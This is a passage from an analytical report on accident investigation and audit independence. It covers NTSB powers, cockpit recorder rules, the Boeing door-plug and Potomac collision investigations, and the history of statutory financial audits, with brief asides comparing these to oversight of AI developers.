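| Other aircraft of 59,525 pounds or more, with 29 or fewer passenger seats | If built on or after February 2, 2027 |
| Lighter aircraft that must already carry a voice recorder | If built on or after February 2, 2029 |

Older business jets and other small aircraft can keep their two-hour recorders.

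The FAA found that a 25-hour recorder costs at most about $5,200 more than a two-hour one, so cost does not explain the delay for new aircraft. Retrofitting costs more because the operator has to buy a whole new unit for about $25,000. The FAA estimated the total at roughly $582 million for a fleet of 23,273 aircraft. The NTSB counted only 13,500 aircraft that would need a new recorder, and the recorder manufacturer L3Harris counted 8,243.

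Pilots and their unions objected mainly because of privacy. A 25-hour recording can include conversations from earlier flights that have nothing to do with the accident. Pilots feared that employers or prosecutors would use these against them, and some warned that crews would start to censor themselves, which would be dangerous in a cockpit. The FAA replied that its rules forbid it to use the recordings to fine pilots or take away their certificates, but acknowledged that it cannot control what an airline does with a recording once the recorder is returned. The unions' concern is reasonable, but it is a better reason to restrict how employers use the recordings than to erase them.

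A longer loop only delays overwriting. It would probably have saved the audio in both the JFK and Alaska cases, since someone would have had a day to act instead of two hours. But if an airline takes several days to recognise a reportable event and keeps flying the aircraft, the recording will still be lost.

### Duties that begin before the accident

At both JFK and Portland, the law required the operator to preserve the recording without waiting for the NTSB to ask. A duty that began only when the NTSB asked would have been even weaker, because the board can't ask about an event it hasn't heard of. But an automatic duty also needs someone specific to carry it out. Alaska Airlines has since made dispatchers, flight operations staff and maintenance controllers responsible as well as pilots, and the NTSB thinks this would probably have saved the Portland audio.

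Some of the evidence about the door plug had been lost before the accident. Boeing workers had opened the plug in September 2023 to reach faulty rivets. When the NTSB asked for security video of the work, Boeing replied that it kept such footage for only 30 days (UPI, 2024), so the video was gone more than two months before the plug blew off. A duty to preserve evidence that starts only after an accident could not have saved it. Records have to be kept for longer than a fault can stay hidden, and anyone deciding how long an AI developer should keep its logs faces the same problem.

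Investigators also had no removal record for the plug. Boeing's procedures required staff to create one whenever they opened a plug, both to document the work and to trigger an inspection after they closed it, but nobody did. Investigators used marks on the recovered plug and a factory photograph of it closed without some of its hardware to work out that the bolts were missing. They interviewed the production staff, but none of them said they knew who had opened it.

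## Compelled access and the examined firm's part in the investigation

Boeing's workers had never made a removal record, so nobody could recover one. But the NTSB had a legal right to see the records that did exist, inspect the factory, and question its workers. Boeing engineers also worked alongside the NTSB's investigators. In American accident investigations, the board can force a company to hand over evidence, and it usually invites the same company to help gather it.

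### Subpoenas, entry and testing

The board's main powers are in Title 49 of the U.S. Code. Section 1113 lets it hold hearings, put witnesses under oath and subpoena testimony and evidence from anywhere in the country. The chairman or a delegate signs each subpoena, so the board can issue one without a judge's permission.

Under Section 1134 of the U.S. Code, an investigator who shows credentials and written notice of authority may enter property where an accident happened or where wreckage lies, and "do anything necessary" to investigate. During reasonable hours, investigators may also inspect any related record, process or facility, including a factory far from the crash.

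The board alone decides how to test the evidence, who runs each test and who may watch. A manufacturer cannot insist on testing a suspect part in its own laboratory and reporting the result. This is especially important when a test destroys the part, because nobody can repeat the test.

In 2024 Congress gave the board the power to require operators, manufacturers and their suppliers to provide recorded information, along with whatever it needs to read and interpret that information. The board can also demand design data to run its own physics simulations. Otherwise, it might have to trust a simulation by the company whose product it was investigating.

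Under section 1131 of the U.S. Code, an NTSB investigation takes priority over any other federal agency's, except in major marine accidents. In practice, the board gets first access to the wreckage and the witnesses. Other agencies can still investigate and collect their own information, but under the Code of Federal Regulations (2022) they should coordinate with the NTSB to avoid interfering with its work.

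The NTSB gives up the lead to the FBI if the Attorney General, after consulting the board's chairman, finds that the circumstances reasonably indicate an intentional criminal act. The NTSB may still continue its own investigation. Congress added this rule in 2000, four years after TWA Flight 800 exploded off Long Island and the FBI, which suspected a bomb, clashed with the NTSB over the evidence. Suspected carelessness does not trigger the rule. For example, the NTSB kept the lead on the door-plug accident after the Justice Department opened a criminal investigation in 2024.

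### When a witness refuses

The board cannot enforce a subpoena by itself. If a company or witness refuses to comply, the board has to sue in a federal district court, where a judge decides whether to order compliance. Anyone who disobeys the order can be punished for contempt of court. This process sensibly gives a company a hearing before it risks any penalty, but a determined company can also use it to delay complying.

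The NTSB can impose civil penalties, but only for a few violations, such as disturbing wreckage. In 2022 the maximum was $1,850, a trivial amount for an airline.

The NTSB used its subpoena power after the near-collision at JFK in January 2023, which left no usable cockpit audio. Investigators tried to interview the American Airlines crew by video on January 25, in person on February 3 and by video again on February 8 (Maile, 2023, *Investigators subpoena American Airlines crew involved in near-miss at JFK airport*). The pilots refused each time because the board wanted to make audio recordings of the interviews. On February 10 the board subpoenaed all three pilots and gave them seven days to respond.

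The NTSB said American Airlines had cooperated and had cleared the pilots' schedules for the interviews. The board did not need to interview the Delta crew, who had played a smaller part, because it found their written statements sufficient.

The pilots' union supported the refusal. In a statement quoted in Flying's *NTSB Subpoenas American Crew Involved in Near-Collision at JFK*, it argued that witnesses would be less candid on tape and that many would decline to take part if a recording might become available after the investigation. The union also said that NTSB interviewers had historically used a stenographer or taken notes, while the NTSB called recording a longstanding practice. The board had good reason to want an exact record, but the union was right to worry about candour, since a subpoena can make a pilot attend an interview but does little to make the pilot speak frankly.

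The board had the pilots' accounts about a month after the incident, which suggests that the dispute did not turn into a long court case. But in a month the pilots may have forgotten details, such as which task distracted them at a particular taxiway.

### How the party system works

Companies and unions can also take part in an investigation as "parties", supplying experts who work under the NTSB's direction. The investigator in charge chooses the parties from organisations whose employees, activities or products were involved in the accident and that can provide qualified technical staff. After an airline accident, they usually include the airline, the aircraft and engine makers, and the pilots' union. Only the FAA has a right to take part. Where practicable, an organisation must not send anyone directly involved in the accident.

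Each representative signs the NTSB's *Certification of Party Representative*, promising to follow the board's directions and to withhold nothing relevant. They also certify that they are not taking part to prepare for litigation or to represent claimants or insurers.

At the first meeting, the investigator in charge assigns the experts to groups, each covering one aspect of the accident and led by an NTSB investigator. A group might examine the engines or the maintenance records. Members must bring whatever they find to the group's leader before passing it to their own organisation's coordinator. The group writes up its observations in field notes, which every member signs before leaving the scene. A member who disagrees signs anyway and notes the objection. The leader later turns the notes into a factual report and asks the members to check it, but does not need their agreement to finish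 it.

The parties participate directly only in gathering facts. NTSB staff analyze those facts without the parties, although each party may submit proposed findings, probable cause and recommendations for the public file. The board's members then decide the probable cause and recommendations at a public meeting where the parties may not speak.

Lawyers, including those for the victims' families, and insurers cannot serve as party representatives. Their job is to limit what a client pays or increase what it receives, which gives them a reason to steer the investigation toward a version of events that helps the client. The rule cannot remove the conflict of interest entirely, because an engineer from the manufacturer still works for a likely defendant, and the company may later use the facts in court.

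The older rules let a lawyer represent and advise a witness during an interview but gave little detail about how. Since 2017, a witness may bring only one representative, who can still be a lawyer but may not add to the testimony or argue for the witness's employer. Investigators can remove a representative who does either. These limits make it harder for a company to manage what its employees say.

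While an investigation is under way, the parties also need the NTSB's permission to release information, whereas OpenAI, the company being examined, could redact METR's report.

### The case for and against

The NTSB could not handle its workload without outside help. Its staff of about 400 handles about 2,000 aviation accidents and incidents a year, plus about 500 accidents in other kinds of transport, according to the board's *The Party System*. The staff was about the same size in 1998, when Jim Hall, then the board's chairman, defended the party system to a lawyers' conference. In *Remarks of Jim Hall, Chairman*, Hall (1998) doubted that the board could finish its investigations on time without either the parties or far more resources.

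More money would not entirely solve the problem, because nobody knows an aircraft as well as the company that designed it. An outside engineer might need months to learn what one of the manufacturer's specialists could explain in an afternoon. Taking part in the investigation also lets a manufacturer learn of a defect and start fixing it in the rest of the fleet before the final report.

Defenders of the system also argue that the parties check each other's claims. An airline may want to blame the aircraft, its manufacturer may want to blame the pilots, and the pilots' union will object if the evidence against them is weak. Salon (1999) describes this as the claim that a universal conflict of interest leads to balanced findings. The argument is reasonable when the parties can all see the same wreckage, but much weaker when the important evidence is in one company's files, because the others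 don't know what to ask for.

The TWA 800 investigation exposed this weakness. The board came to believe that fuel vapour in the centre tank had exploded, and Boeing said it had no studies proving or disproving that theory. The company had in fact studied flammable vapour in the centre tanks of military 747s, but this emerged only later. The other parties could not have supplied the study, whether Boeing hid it or had lost track of it.

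*INTEGRITY IN GOVERNMENT?* (2016), an article on a crash-litigation blog, goes further. It compares the manufacturer to a fox guarding the henhouse and argues that the party system is why the board "virtually always" finds pilot error. Lawyers who sue manufacturers have an obvious interest in this view, and the claim is exaggerated. After a USAir 737 crashed near Pittsburgh in 1994, Boeing argued that the pilots might have caused the fatal rudder movement, but the NTSB blamed a jammed valve in the rudder's controls. Subtler bias is harder to rule out, because a finding based on incomplete evidence can look sound.

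The industry wanted a larger role. A commission on aviation policy chaired by Norman Mineta, a former congressman, had recommended letting the parties take part in the analysis as well as the fact-finding. Hall replied that this would make the parties who took part more confident and everyone else more suspicious. He asked the RAND Corporation, a research institute, to review the whole system.

*Safety in the Skies* (Lebow, Sarsfield and colleagues, 2000) concluded that the party system worked well under most circumstances, but that its conflicts of interest could damage an investigation's integrity or appear to. It recommended strengthening the system rather than abolishing it. It also found that poor training, equipment and facilities seriously threatened the board's ability to lead investigations. These problems were connected, because a board that cannot run a test or check a calculation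 itself has to rely more on the parties.

In 2006 the Code of Federal Regulations did not require a party to share its internal reviews. Since 2017, a company that reviews its own procedures because of an accident must tell the investigator in charge and hand over the findings, even if it considers some of them legally privileged. In 2024 Congress also gave the board power over design data, which reduces its dependence on manufacturers. But the board has no more staff than it had when RAND studied it, and it still depends on help from companies it may have to blame.

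### Boeing and the door plug

Boeing became a party to the NTSB's door-plug investigation on January 7, 2024, two days after the accident. Jennifer Homendy, the NTSB's chair, told a Senate committee on March 6 that Boeing had not provided key documents or access to key personnel, according to AviationPros' *Sen. Cantwell to Boeing* (2024). Investigators wanted records of who had opened and closed the plug, and the names of the 25 people on the factory's door team.

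Boeing replied that it had named some employees early in the investigation and had now supplied the full list. It also said that it would have no documents to share if nobody had documented the work, and the final report confirmed that nobody had. Boeing's position on the names was weaker, because a company knows who is on its own teams. Investigators should not have needed a Senate hearing to get a complete list.

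The board could have used a subpoena to get the list, but public criticism worked faster. A week after the hearing, Homendy told senators that she had asked Boeing's chief executive, David Calhoun, to identify the people who had worked on the plug, and that he could not. She also worried that the public focus on individual names would discourage factory workers from talking to investigators.

The second dispute began on June 25, when Elizabeth Lund, a senior Boeing executive responsible for quality, briefed journalists about improvements at the company. She discussed the accident and its possible causes without the NTSB's permission. Two days later, the NTSB (2024) wrote to Calhoun, calling this a blatant violation of the party agreement. Some of what Lund had said was inaccurate or new to the NTSB, which also accused Boeing of withholding information.

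In the letter, the board also objected that Boeing had portrayed the investigation as a hunt for the person who had worked on the plug. The board was instead trying to establish why the factory's system had failed, and frightened workers would be less willing to help. It was the board's second warning to Boeing that year. The board had also noticed that another Boeing executive had publicly ruled out design and manufacturing as causes of a separate incident while investigators were still considering them.

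The NTSB considered removing Boeing from the investigation but instead imposed the sanctions listed in its *Boeing Sanctioned for Sharing Non-Public Investigative Information With Media* (2024). Boeing would no longer see the information the board produced while establishing the facts. The board would subpoena the company to appear at a hearing in August, where Boeing, unlike the other parties, could not question anyone. The NTSB would also give the Justice Department details of Boeing's disclosures to the media.

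Boeing apologised. The board could not fine the company, and ABC News' *US sanctions Boeing for sharing information about 737 Max 9 investigation* suggests that the board may have kept Boeing as a party because it needed the expertise of Boeing's employees. This is plausible and fits the sanctions, which took away most of the benefits of being a party but still required Boeing to provide evidence and follow the board's rules. But they also gave Boeing's engineers less chance to correct mistakes in the factual record, which could have made the report less accurate.

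The referral to the Justice Department may have worried Boeing more than the NTSB's own sanctions. Prosecutors were already deciding whether to charge the company for breaching a settlement over two earlier 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people. The board would have had much less leverage over a company that was not already in legal trouble.

A year later the board blamed Boeing for the accident, so Boeing's part in the investigation had not protected it from blame. According to Michigan Public (2025), investigators believed that someone had probably thrown the four bolts away, but they still did not know who had reinstalled the plug. They therefore could not ask that worker whether anyone had explained that the job needed a removal record.

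The NTSB could still reach a finding about Boeing. According to its final report, opening a door plug was an unusual job, and nobody experienced in it was on duty when workers opened or closed this one. Boeing's instructions for removing parts were hard to use, and the company had documented problems with workers' compliance for at least ten years. The case for blaming Boeing's training and supervision was therefore strong even without the worker's name, but it depended on older records that Boeing had kept.

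## Protected testimony, published findings and safety recommendations

The American Airlines pilots who refused taped interviews after the near-collision at JFK were worried about who else might hear the tapes. Witnesses who could lose a job or a lawsuit by answering honestly have a reason to be vague. Accident boards therefore try to keep the search for causes separate from efforts to punish or sue. American law only partly supports this separation, because it restricts the use of cockpit recordings and the board's conclusions but leaves most of the underlying facts open to anyone.

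### Causes and blame

Annex 13 makes prevention the only purpose of an investigation, and ICAO's *Manual of Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2015) adds that any proceedings to apportion blame or liability must be separate. A board can still name those whose mistakes contributed to an accident. But its task is to find out what has to change to prevent another accident, while a court decides whether someone broke a duty and what should follow. If a tired pilot misreads a confusing chart, a court may consider only the pilot's conduct, but a board will be more interested in the chart because other pilots are still using it.

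Under section 1114 of Title 49 of the U.S. Code, anyone may request a copy of the records the NTSB receives, with some exceptions. One exception covers trade secrets, but the board may still publish them to protect health and safety, even if the company objects. It must first give the company a chance to comment, unless the delay would be harmful.

Congress gave cockpit recordings much stronger protection in 1982. The board may never release the audio. It must publish the parts of the transcript it considers relevant, either when it holds a public hearing or when it releases most of its other factual reports. The public can therefore read what the pilots said about the emergency, but not their unrelated conversation.

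Section 1154 of the U.S. Code extends these limits to the courts. People suing over a crash cannot normally obtain the recording or the unpublished parts of the transcript. A judge can make an exception only after examining the material privately and deciding that a fair trial requires it. The judge must then keep the material under seal and limit its use to that case.

The same section bars lawyers from using any part of a board report in a civil suit for damages. If juries could read the board's finding of probable cause, airlines and manufacturers would treat the investigation as the start of the trial. Under the NTSB's regulations, the ban covers the report containing the board's conclusions but not its investigators' factual reports. A victim's lawyer can therefore use a factual report to show a jury that four bolts were missing, but has to prove that Boeing was at fault without citing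 the board's conclusions.

Witness statements get less protection than cockpit recordings. Under Annex 13, states should keep statements to investigators confidential unless disclosure would do more good than harm. In the United States, the NTSB routinely puts interview transcripts in its public files.

### Reporting near misses

A pilot who nearly causes an accident is often the only person who knows about it. On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misunderstood a similar approach clearance and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

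The FAA started a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which had no power over pilots, began collecting the reports instead. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System accepts them from pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew. NASA's analysts read each report and may phone the person who filed it. They then remove the identifying information, send back a dated slip as proof of filing, and add the anonymous account to a database that anyone can search. They also alert the FAA and others to urgent hazards.

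FAA rules forbid the agency to use these reports to punish the reporter, unless they concern an accident or a crime. If the agency learns of a violation in another way, such as from radar, it can record the violation but will not fine the reporter or suspend a licence if the reporter meets four conditions. The violation must have been inadvertent, and it must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The FAA must not have found the reporter in violation during the previous five years, and the reporter must have sent the report to NASA within ten days of the violation or of learning about it.

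This is a reasonable trade. The FAA gives up a few penalties for honest mistakes and gets information it would probably never have received otherwise. But the FAA cannot tell from the reports how common a hazard is, because people choose whether to file and are most likely to file when they fear a penalty.

### Does this shield wrongdoers?

Bereaved families can see these protections as favours to the people responsible. A careless pilot may escape suspension by filing a report, and an airline can keep a damning finding of probable cause from the jury.

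The usual reply is that regulators, prosecutors and courts can gather their own evidence, as the Justice Department set out to do after the Boeing door-plug accident. After the collision near Washington in January 2025, victims' relatives sued the government. The plaintiffs did not need the NTSB's opinion to show that the government had breached its duty of care to the people on the airliner, because the Justice Department admitted the breach in court in December, a month before the board reached its conclusions.

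This reply is strongest when the other authorities are capable and the evidence survives. The board has priority, so everyone else may have to wait. Letting another authority go first also causes problems. After an Air France Concorde crashed near Paris in 2000, British investigators complained that the French judicial authorities had kept them from examining some of the wreckage. Since the next crash could happen within weeks, there is a good case for letting the safety investigators go first.

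### The Washington collision, from facts to findings

At 8:48 pm on January 29, 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter collided with a regional jet flying as American Airlines flight 5342 from Wichita, Kansas, over the Potomac River, half a mile from Reagan National Airport. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. The helicopter's crew were conducting a pilot's annual evaluation with night-vision goggles.

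The NTSB published a preliminary report six weeks later, on March 11. Preliminary reports contain facts without analysis or a probable cause, but the board can recommend changes before it determines a probable cause. Homendy told senators in *Written Testimony on NTSB Preliminary Report* that the helicopter route passed so close to the approach to one runway that a helicopter flying at its maximum permitted altitude might have only 75 feet of vertical separation from a landing airliner. In two urgent recommendations, the board asked the FAA to close that stretch of the route whenever the runway was in use and to give helicopters another route. The Transportation Secretary, who had already temporarily restricted helicopter flights there, acted on the recommendations immediately.

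Investigators had also looked for earlier near misses. They counted 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024, or about 13 a day, when an airliner and a helicopter near the airport came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically. In 85 cases the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and 200 feet vertically. Voluntary reports and FAA records going back to 2011 showed the same pattern, but collecting reports does little good unless someone with the power to change a route studies them.

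The NTSB held a public hearing from July 30 to August 1, with 33 hours of testimony. When the hearing opened, the board released factual reports and the transcripts of both cockpit recordings, as section 1114 requires. Outsiders could therefore check the evidence six months before the board announced its conclusions.

On January 27, 2026, the members approved 74 findings and 50 recommendations, with 33 of the recommendations going to the FAA and eight to the Army. The probable cause, quoted in FLYING Magazine's *NTSB Issues Recommendations After Fatal D.C. Collision*, begins with the FAA's "placement of a helicopter route in close proximity to a runway approach path". It also includes the agency's failure to review its routes and data or act on earlier advice, and its overreliance on pilots to see and avoid each other.

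NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) describes several other problems that blaming a single culprit would have obscured. Charts for airline pilots did not show the helicopter routes that crossed their approach. Some helicopter operators wrongly thought that staying below the published altitude would keep them clear of airliners. The Army had no programme for monitoring flight data from helicopters near major airports, so its safety staff did not notice that crews routinely flew too high. Controllers were busy and used separate radio frequencies for helicopters and airliners, and blocked transmissions cut off parts of crucial instructions.

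### What recipients owe the board

The FAA could legally have rejected all 33 of the NTSB's recommendations, but the Transportation Secretary must answer each one in writing within 90 days. The Secretary must state whether the department will adopt the recommendation in full, in part or not at all, and give a timetable for what it accepts and reasons for what it refuses. The public can read the reply.

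The board then classifies the response as acceptable or unacceptable and eventually closes the recommendation. In 2025 the NTSB closed 113 recommendations as acceptable and 12 as unacceptable, which suggests an adoption rate of 90 percent. For 2024, Homendy gave a rate of 77 percent, excluding recommendations that had become irrelevant or been replaced by newer ones.

These figures flatter the recipients, because they exclude recommendations that remain open. An agency can ignore a recommendation for years without lowering the rate. The problem is clear from the board's 2025 figures for federal agencies:

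| Recipient | Closed, acceptable | Closed, unacceptable | Still open, response unacceptable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FAA | 9 | 6 | 60 |
| Federal Railroad Administration | 5 | 0 | 38 |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | 5 | 0 | 62 |
| Coast Guard | 9 | 1 | 11 |
| All Transportation Department agencies and the Coast Guard | 36 | 7 | 197 |

The railway and highway regulators had perfect records if only closed cases are counted. The rate also gives easy and difficult requests the same weight. One of the 2025 successes was an advisory bulletin, which took the regulator little effort and encouraged pipeline companies to adopt safety management systems without requiring them to.

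However, counting recommendations misses changes that companies make during an investigation. The NTSB recorded 356 such safety actions in 2025. For instance, after a light rail vehicle failed to stop at the end of the line in Norristown, Pennsylvania, the operator cut the speed limit on the approach to the final station from 15 mph to 5 mph and installed devices to stop trains that overran the platform.

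### Eighteen years of advice on position receivers

One recommendation the FAA had not completed concerned a system called ADS-B. An aircraft with ADS-B Out broadcasts its position, and one with ADS-B In receives other aircraft's broadcasts and can warn its pilots about nearby traffic. The FAA has required ADS-B Out in most controlled airspace since 2020 but has never required ADS-B In. The NTSB has recommended ADS-B In since 2008, according to CBS News' *Deal on stalled airline safety bill announced by Cruz* (2026). It repeated the recommendation after a 2019 midair collision near Ketchikan, Alaska, according to Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Chair Testifies Before Senate Commerce Committee on DCA Crash Investigation*.

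The regional jet had an older collision avoidance system, which worked as designed. But at low altitude that system does not issue instructions to climb or descend, because of the risk of false alarms and of directing pilots into the ground. The NTSB (2026) found in a simulation that an ADS-B In system would have warned the jet's crew of the helicopter 59 seconds before the collision and again 35 seconds before it. Homendy said the receivers would have prevented the accident. That is likely but not certain, since a simulation can show when a warning would have sounded but not how the pilots would have responded. The helicopter was also not broadcasting its position, and ABC News' *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms to prevent another* (2026) reports that its ADS-B Out was not working in any case.

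The FAA had a better excuse in 2008 than in 2025, because many aircraft did not broadcast their positions before 2020 and a receiver would have missed much of the traffic. Cost was another objection, particularly for owners of small private aircraft. But Homendy told senators that portable receivers cost as little as $400, and American Airlines had already fitted ADS-B In to 298 of its Airbus A321s, at around $50,000 each.

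In December 2025, the Senate unanimously passed the ROTOR Act, which would require the receivers. The Pentagon endorsed the bill, then withdrew its support days before the House vote, citing costs and security risks (CBS News, *House passes ALERT Act aviation safety bill*). The bill fell one vote short in the House. The leaders of the House transport and armed services committees had introduced their own bill, the ALERT Act, which they said would address all 50 recommendations.

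The board disagreed. On February 26, 2026, Homendy, Graham and colleagues (2026) told the committees in a letter that they could not support the bill in its current form, partly because it did not require ADS-B In wherever the FAA requires ADS-B Out. Board members from both parties signed the letter. The committees then revised the bill with the board's help, and in March the NTSB accepted in its *Statement from the National Transportation Safety Board* (2026) that the new text would address its recommendations once the agencies had carried it out. The House passed the revised bill 396 to 10. Senators still thought it too weak, and the two chambers negotiated until the autumn.

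Lawmakers announced a final agreement on December 7, 2026, under the ROTOR Act's name. It would require ADS-B In by the end of 2031 on aircraft already required to have ADS-B Out, including military ones. Some operators could get two more years to install systems built into the cockpit. The agreement would also narrow the exception that lets military aircraft fly without broadcasting, so that training flights like the Black Hawk's would no longer qualify. According to IANS's *US lawmakers reach aviation safety deal* (2026), published the next day, Congress had not yet passed the agreement, but congressional leaders expected to include it in a year-end package. At that point, 47 of the 50 recommendations were still open, according to Daleo's *Congress Strikes Deal on ADS-B Legislation* (2026).

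If Congress passes the agreement, the receivers will become compulsory 23 years after the board first recommended them. It does not follow that the board's recommendations should be binding. A regulator normally has to weigh the cost of a measure against other uses of the money, and the NTSB does not. If its recommendations were binding, the board would also have to investigate its own rules, as the CAB once did. But the delay shows that even a highly respected board may need Congress, and sometimes a disaster, to get its advice adopted.

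### Has independent investigation made flying safer?

Flying has become much safer. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT calculated that between 1968 and 1977 airlines worldwide had one passenger death for every 350,000 boardings. Between 2018 and 2022 they had one for every 13.7 million, a roughly 39-fold improvement. Before the Washington collision, American airlines had gone almost 16 years without a major fatal crash.

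It is much harder to establish how much of this improvement came from accident investigation, let alone from making the investigators independent. Accident rates were already falling before Congress separated the NTSB from the Transportation Department. Jet engines were more reliable than piston engines, and radar, simulators and weather forecasts all improved. No country adopted an independent board while keeping everything else the same, and Britain achieved an excellent safety record with its investigators still inside the transport ministry. The NTSB concedes that its full impact "can be difficult to quantify", because success means preventing accidents.

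The best evidence comes from tracing specific changes to the crashes that prompted them. In 1978 a United crew circling Portland, Oregon, became so preoccupied with a landing gear problem that they ran out of fuel, and ten people died. The flight engineer had mentioned the fuel, but not forcefully enough, and the captain had not taken it in. The NTSB recommended training captains to listen and other crew members to speak up. United began such training in 1981, drawing on NASA's research, and it is now standard around the world.

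Even in these cases, the investigators share the credit. After the 1974 crash near Dulles, the FAA ordered airlines to install alarms that warn pilots when they are too close to the ground. Don Bateman, an engineer, had developed the alarm several years earlier, and some airlines already used it. The crash and the attention it received helped make the alarm compulsory. Otherwise, some airlines would probably have kept flying without it.

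The NTSB investigates highway crashes with the same independence as aviation accidents, yet more than 35,000 people still die on American roads each year. It can examine only a few of those crashes, and its advice has to reach millions of drivers and 50 state governments. In aviation it deals with a few manufacturers, a limited number of airlines and one main regulator, all of which have strong commercial or political reasons to prevent the next crash. Investigation has probably saved many lives in aviation, but partly because the industry was unusually well placed to use what investigators learned.

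## How financial auditors became independent of company management

A company chooses and pays its financial auditor, whereas an airline does not choose or pay the board that investigates its crashes. Lawmakers have mostly left the auditing arrangement in place and tried to limit the harm it does, usually after a large fraud.

### Shareholders as auditors in Victorian Britain

In the early 1840s, fraudulent companies were taking money from British investors who had no reliable way to see the accounts. A parliamentary committee under William Gladstone, then trade minister, concluded that regular and honestly audited accounts would expose mismanagement. The Joint Stock Companies Act 1844 let people form a company simply by registering it, but required the company to have its accounts audited.

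*Development of the statutory financial audit*, a paper for an official inquiry into the British audit market, lists past rules that seem similar to today's. Shareholders had to appoint at least one auditor each year, and if they did not, the government's Board of Trade appointed one. Auditors could inspect the books at any reasonable time. Directors had to send every shareholder the balance sheet and the auditors' report before the meeting that considered them.

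But the Act did not ensure that auditors were independent or competent. Shareholders could pick a fellow shareholder who knew nothing about bookkeeping or was a friend of the directors.

Parliament made audits optional in 1856. Robert Lowe, the minister in charge of the bill, did not want to put "the slightest obstacle" in the way of people forming limited companies. The new Act included model rules that were in some ways better than the old compulsory ones. They barred directors from serving as auditors, let auditors hire accountants at the company's expense, and required auditors to report to the shareholders instead of the directors. But a company could leave these rules out of its constitution, and companies with something to hide had the most reason to do so.

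The City of Glasgow Bank, which had the third-largest branch network in the United Kingdom, failed in October 1878. Its June balance sheet had shown about £1.5 million more in assets than in liabilities, but after the collapse outside accountants found a shortfall of £5.2 million. Button, Knott and colleagues describe the fraud in a Bank of England article, *Desperate adventurers and men of straw*. Four borrowers accounted for three-quarters of the bank's loans, and the bank had recorded their collateral at values the borrowers themselves seem to have supplied.

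The bank's shareholders had unlimited liability, so they had to cover its debts. The liquidators demanded a total of £2,750 per share, and only a third of the shareholders could pay even the first £500 in full. Seven of the bank's managers and directors went to prison. Other banks began hiring outside auditors to reassure their own shareholders, and Button and colleagues report that the Companies Act 1879 then made outside audits compulsory for banks. An outside audit would probably have caught the fraud much earlier, because other Scottish banks found the bad loans as soon as they insisted on an independent examination.

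Parliament made audits compulsory for most other companies in 1900 and barred directors and officers from auditing their own company. It did not generally require auditors to have professional qualifications until the late 1940s.

### How suspicious must an auditor be?

A compulsory audit is of little use if the auditor can accept whatever the manager says. In the Kingston Cotton Mill case of 1896, the Court of Appeal considered how far an auditor may rely on a manager's word. The mill's manager had exaggerated the quantity and value of its cotton and yarn at the end of each year from 1890 to 1893 to make a failing business look prosperous. The auditors accepted his figures without checking the stock, and the company paid dividends out of profits that did not exist.

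The auditors could have compared the stock at the start of each year with the year's purchases and sales, and noticed that the manager's closing figure was implausible. The court still found they had not been negligent. Lord Justice Lindley said that taking stock was not part of an auditor's duty. Lord Justice Lopes called the auditor "a watch-dog, but not a bloodhound", who could trust long-serving staff but had to probe anything suspicious "to the bottom".

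Accountants could not reasonably be expected to value yarn, but the ruling let a manager supply the main evidence about his own performance. It also gave auditors a reason not to look too hard, because they had no duty to follow up warning signs they hadn't noticed.

The court had been stricter the year before, in the London and General Bank case. The bank's auditor had found that its loans were poorly secured and told the directors, but he gave the shareholders only a vague hint. The court held him liable. According to *Lessons of auditors' responsibilities* (Chandler, 1996), the two decisions appeared to settle a question accountants had disagreed about. In 1918 an official review of company law cited both cases as a reason not to change the auditor's responsibility.

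### Why America chose private auditors

After the stock market crash of 1929, the US Congress wanted companies that sold shares to the public to publish reliable accounts. Government employees already checked banks' accounts, and the bill that became the Securities Act of 1933 originally provided for government audits of these companies too, paid for by their registration fees.

Colonel Arthur Carter, president of the New York State Society of Certified Public Accountants, persuaded a Senate committee to require audits by independent private accountants rather than government auditors. He argued that private firms already knew the companies and could work faster and more cheaply. He also doubted that the government could recruit five or six hundred good accountants. Carter answered "Our conscience" when Senator Alben Barkley asked who audited the auditors.

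Wiesen (1978), in *The Securities Acts and Independent Auditors*, found from the record of the hearings that the senators knew little about auditing and were impatient with the subject. The senators asked about accountants' competence but hardly discussed their independence, although companies would not have paid government auditors directly.

Carter may still have been right to oppose government audits. He told the senators that 85 percent of companies on the New York Stock Exchange already had independent audits, and Wiesen thinks the registration fees would have paid for only very limited government audits. But Congress adopted the modern arrangement without seriously examining its main weakness.

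### The fake drug business at McKesson & Robbins

Five years later, investigators discovered that F. Donald Coster, the president of the drug company McKesson & Robbins, was a convicted swindler named Philip Musica. Musica and three brothers, who also used false names, had invented a large trade in crude drugs. The paperwork came from five Canadian suppliers, a sales agency and a Montreal banking firm, all either fictitious or fronts. The company's 1937 accounts included about $10 million of inventory and $9 million of customers' debts that did not exist.

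The auditors, Price, Waterhouse & Co., had worked for Musica's businesses for 14 years. According to TIME's *Price, Water-house Pays*, Musica used their audits to win the support of respectable bankers. A letter to members from the American Institute of Accountants (1939) reports that the firm spent 21,000 hours on the 1937 audit. Its staff compared invoices with ledgers and received forged confirmations by post in the names of the suppliers who were supposedly storing the drugs. The auditors discussed writing to the customers to ask whether they owed the money, but Musica asked them not to. They agreed, partly because the accounts looked so healthy.

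The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which Congress had created in 1934 to regulate the share markets, held hearings on the case. The SEC's *Accounting Series Releases* (1968) reprint its conclusion that the auditors had mostly followed the profession's normal procedures but had not been vigilant or inquisitive enough. They had spent about 97 percent of their time on the company's other businesses, which were mostly wholesale, leaving little time for the two units where the fraud occurred. Those units held some 30 percent of the reported assets.

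Price, Waterhouse argued that no affordable audit could uncover a conspiracy led by the company's own president. The SEC disagreed, and pointed out that checking every transaction would only have meant reading more fake documents. The auditors needed evidence that the company had not created. In 1939 the profession made it normal to attend stock counts and ask customers directly what they owed, so American auditors could no longer rely on a manager's word as the Kingston auditors had. Outside confirmation has limits too, since the fake suppliers had confirmed everything.

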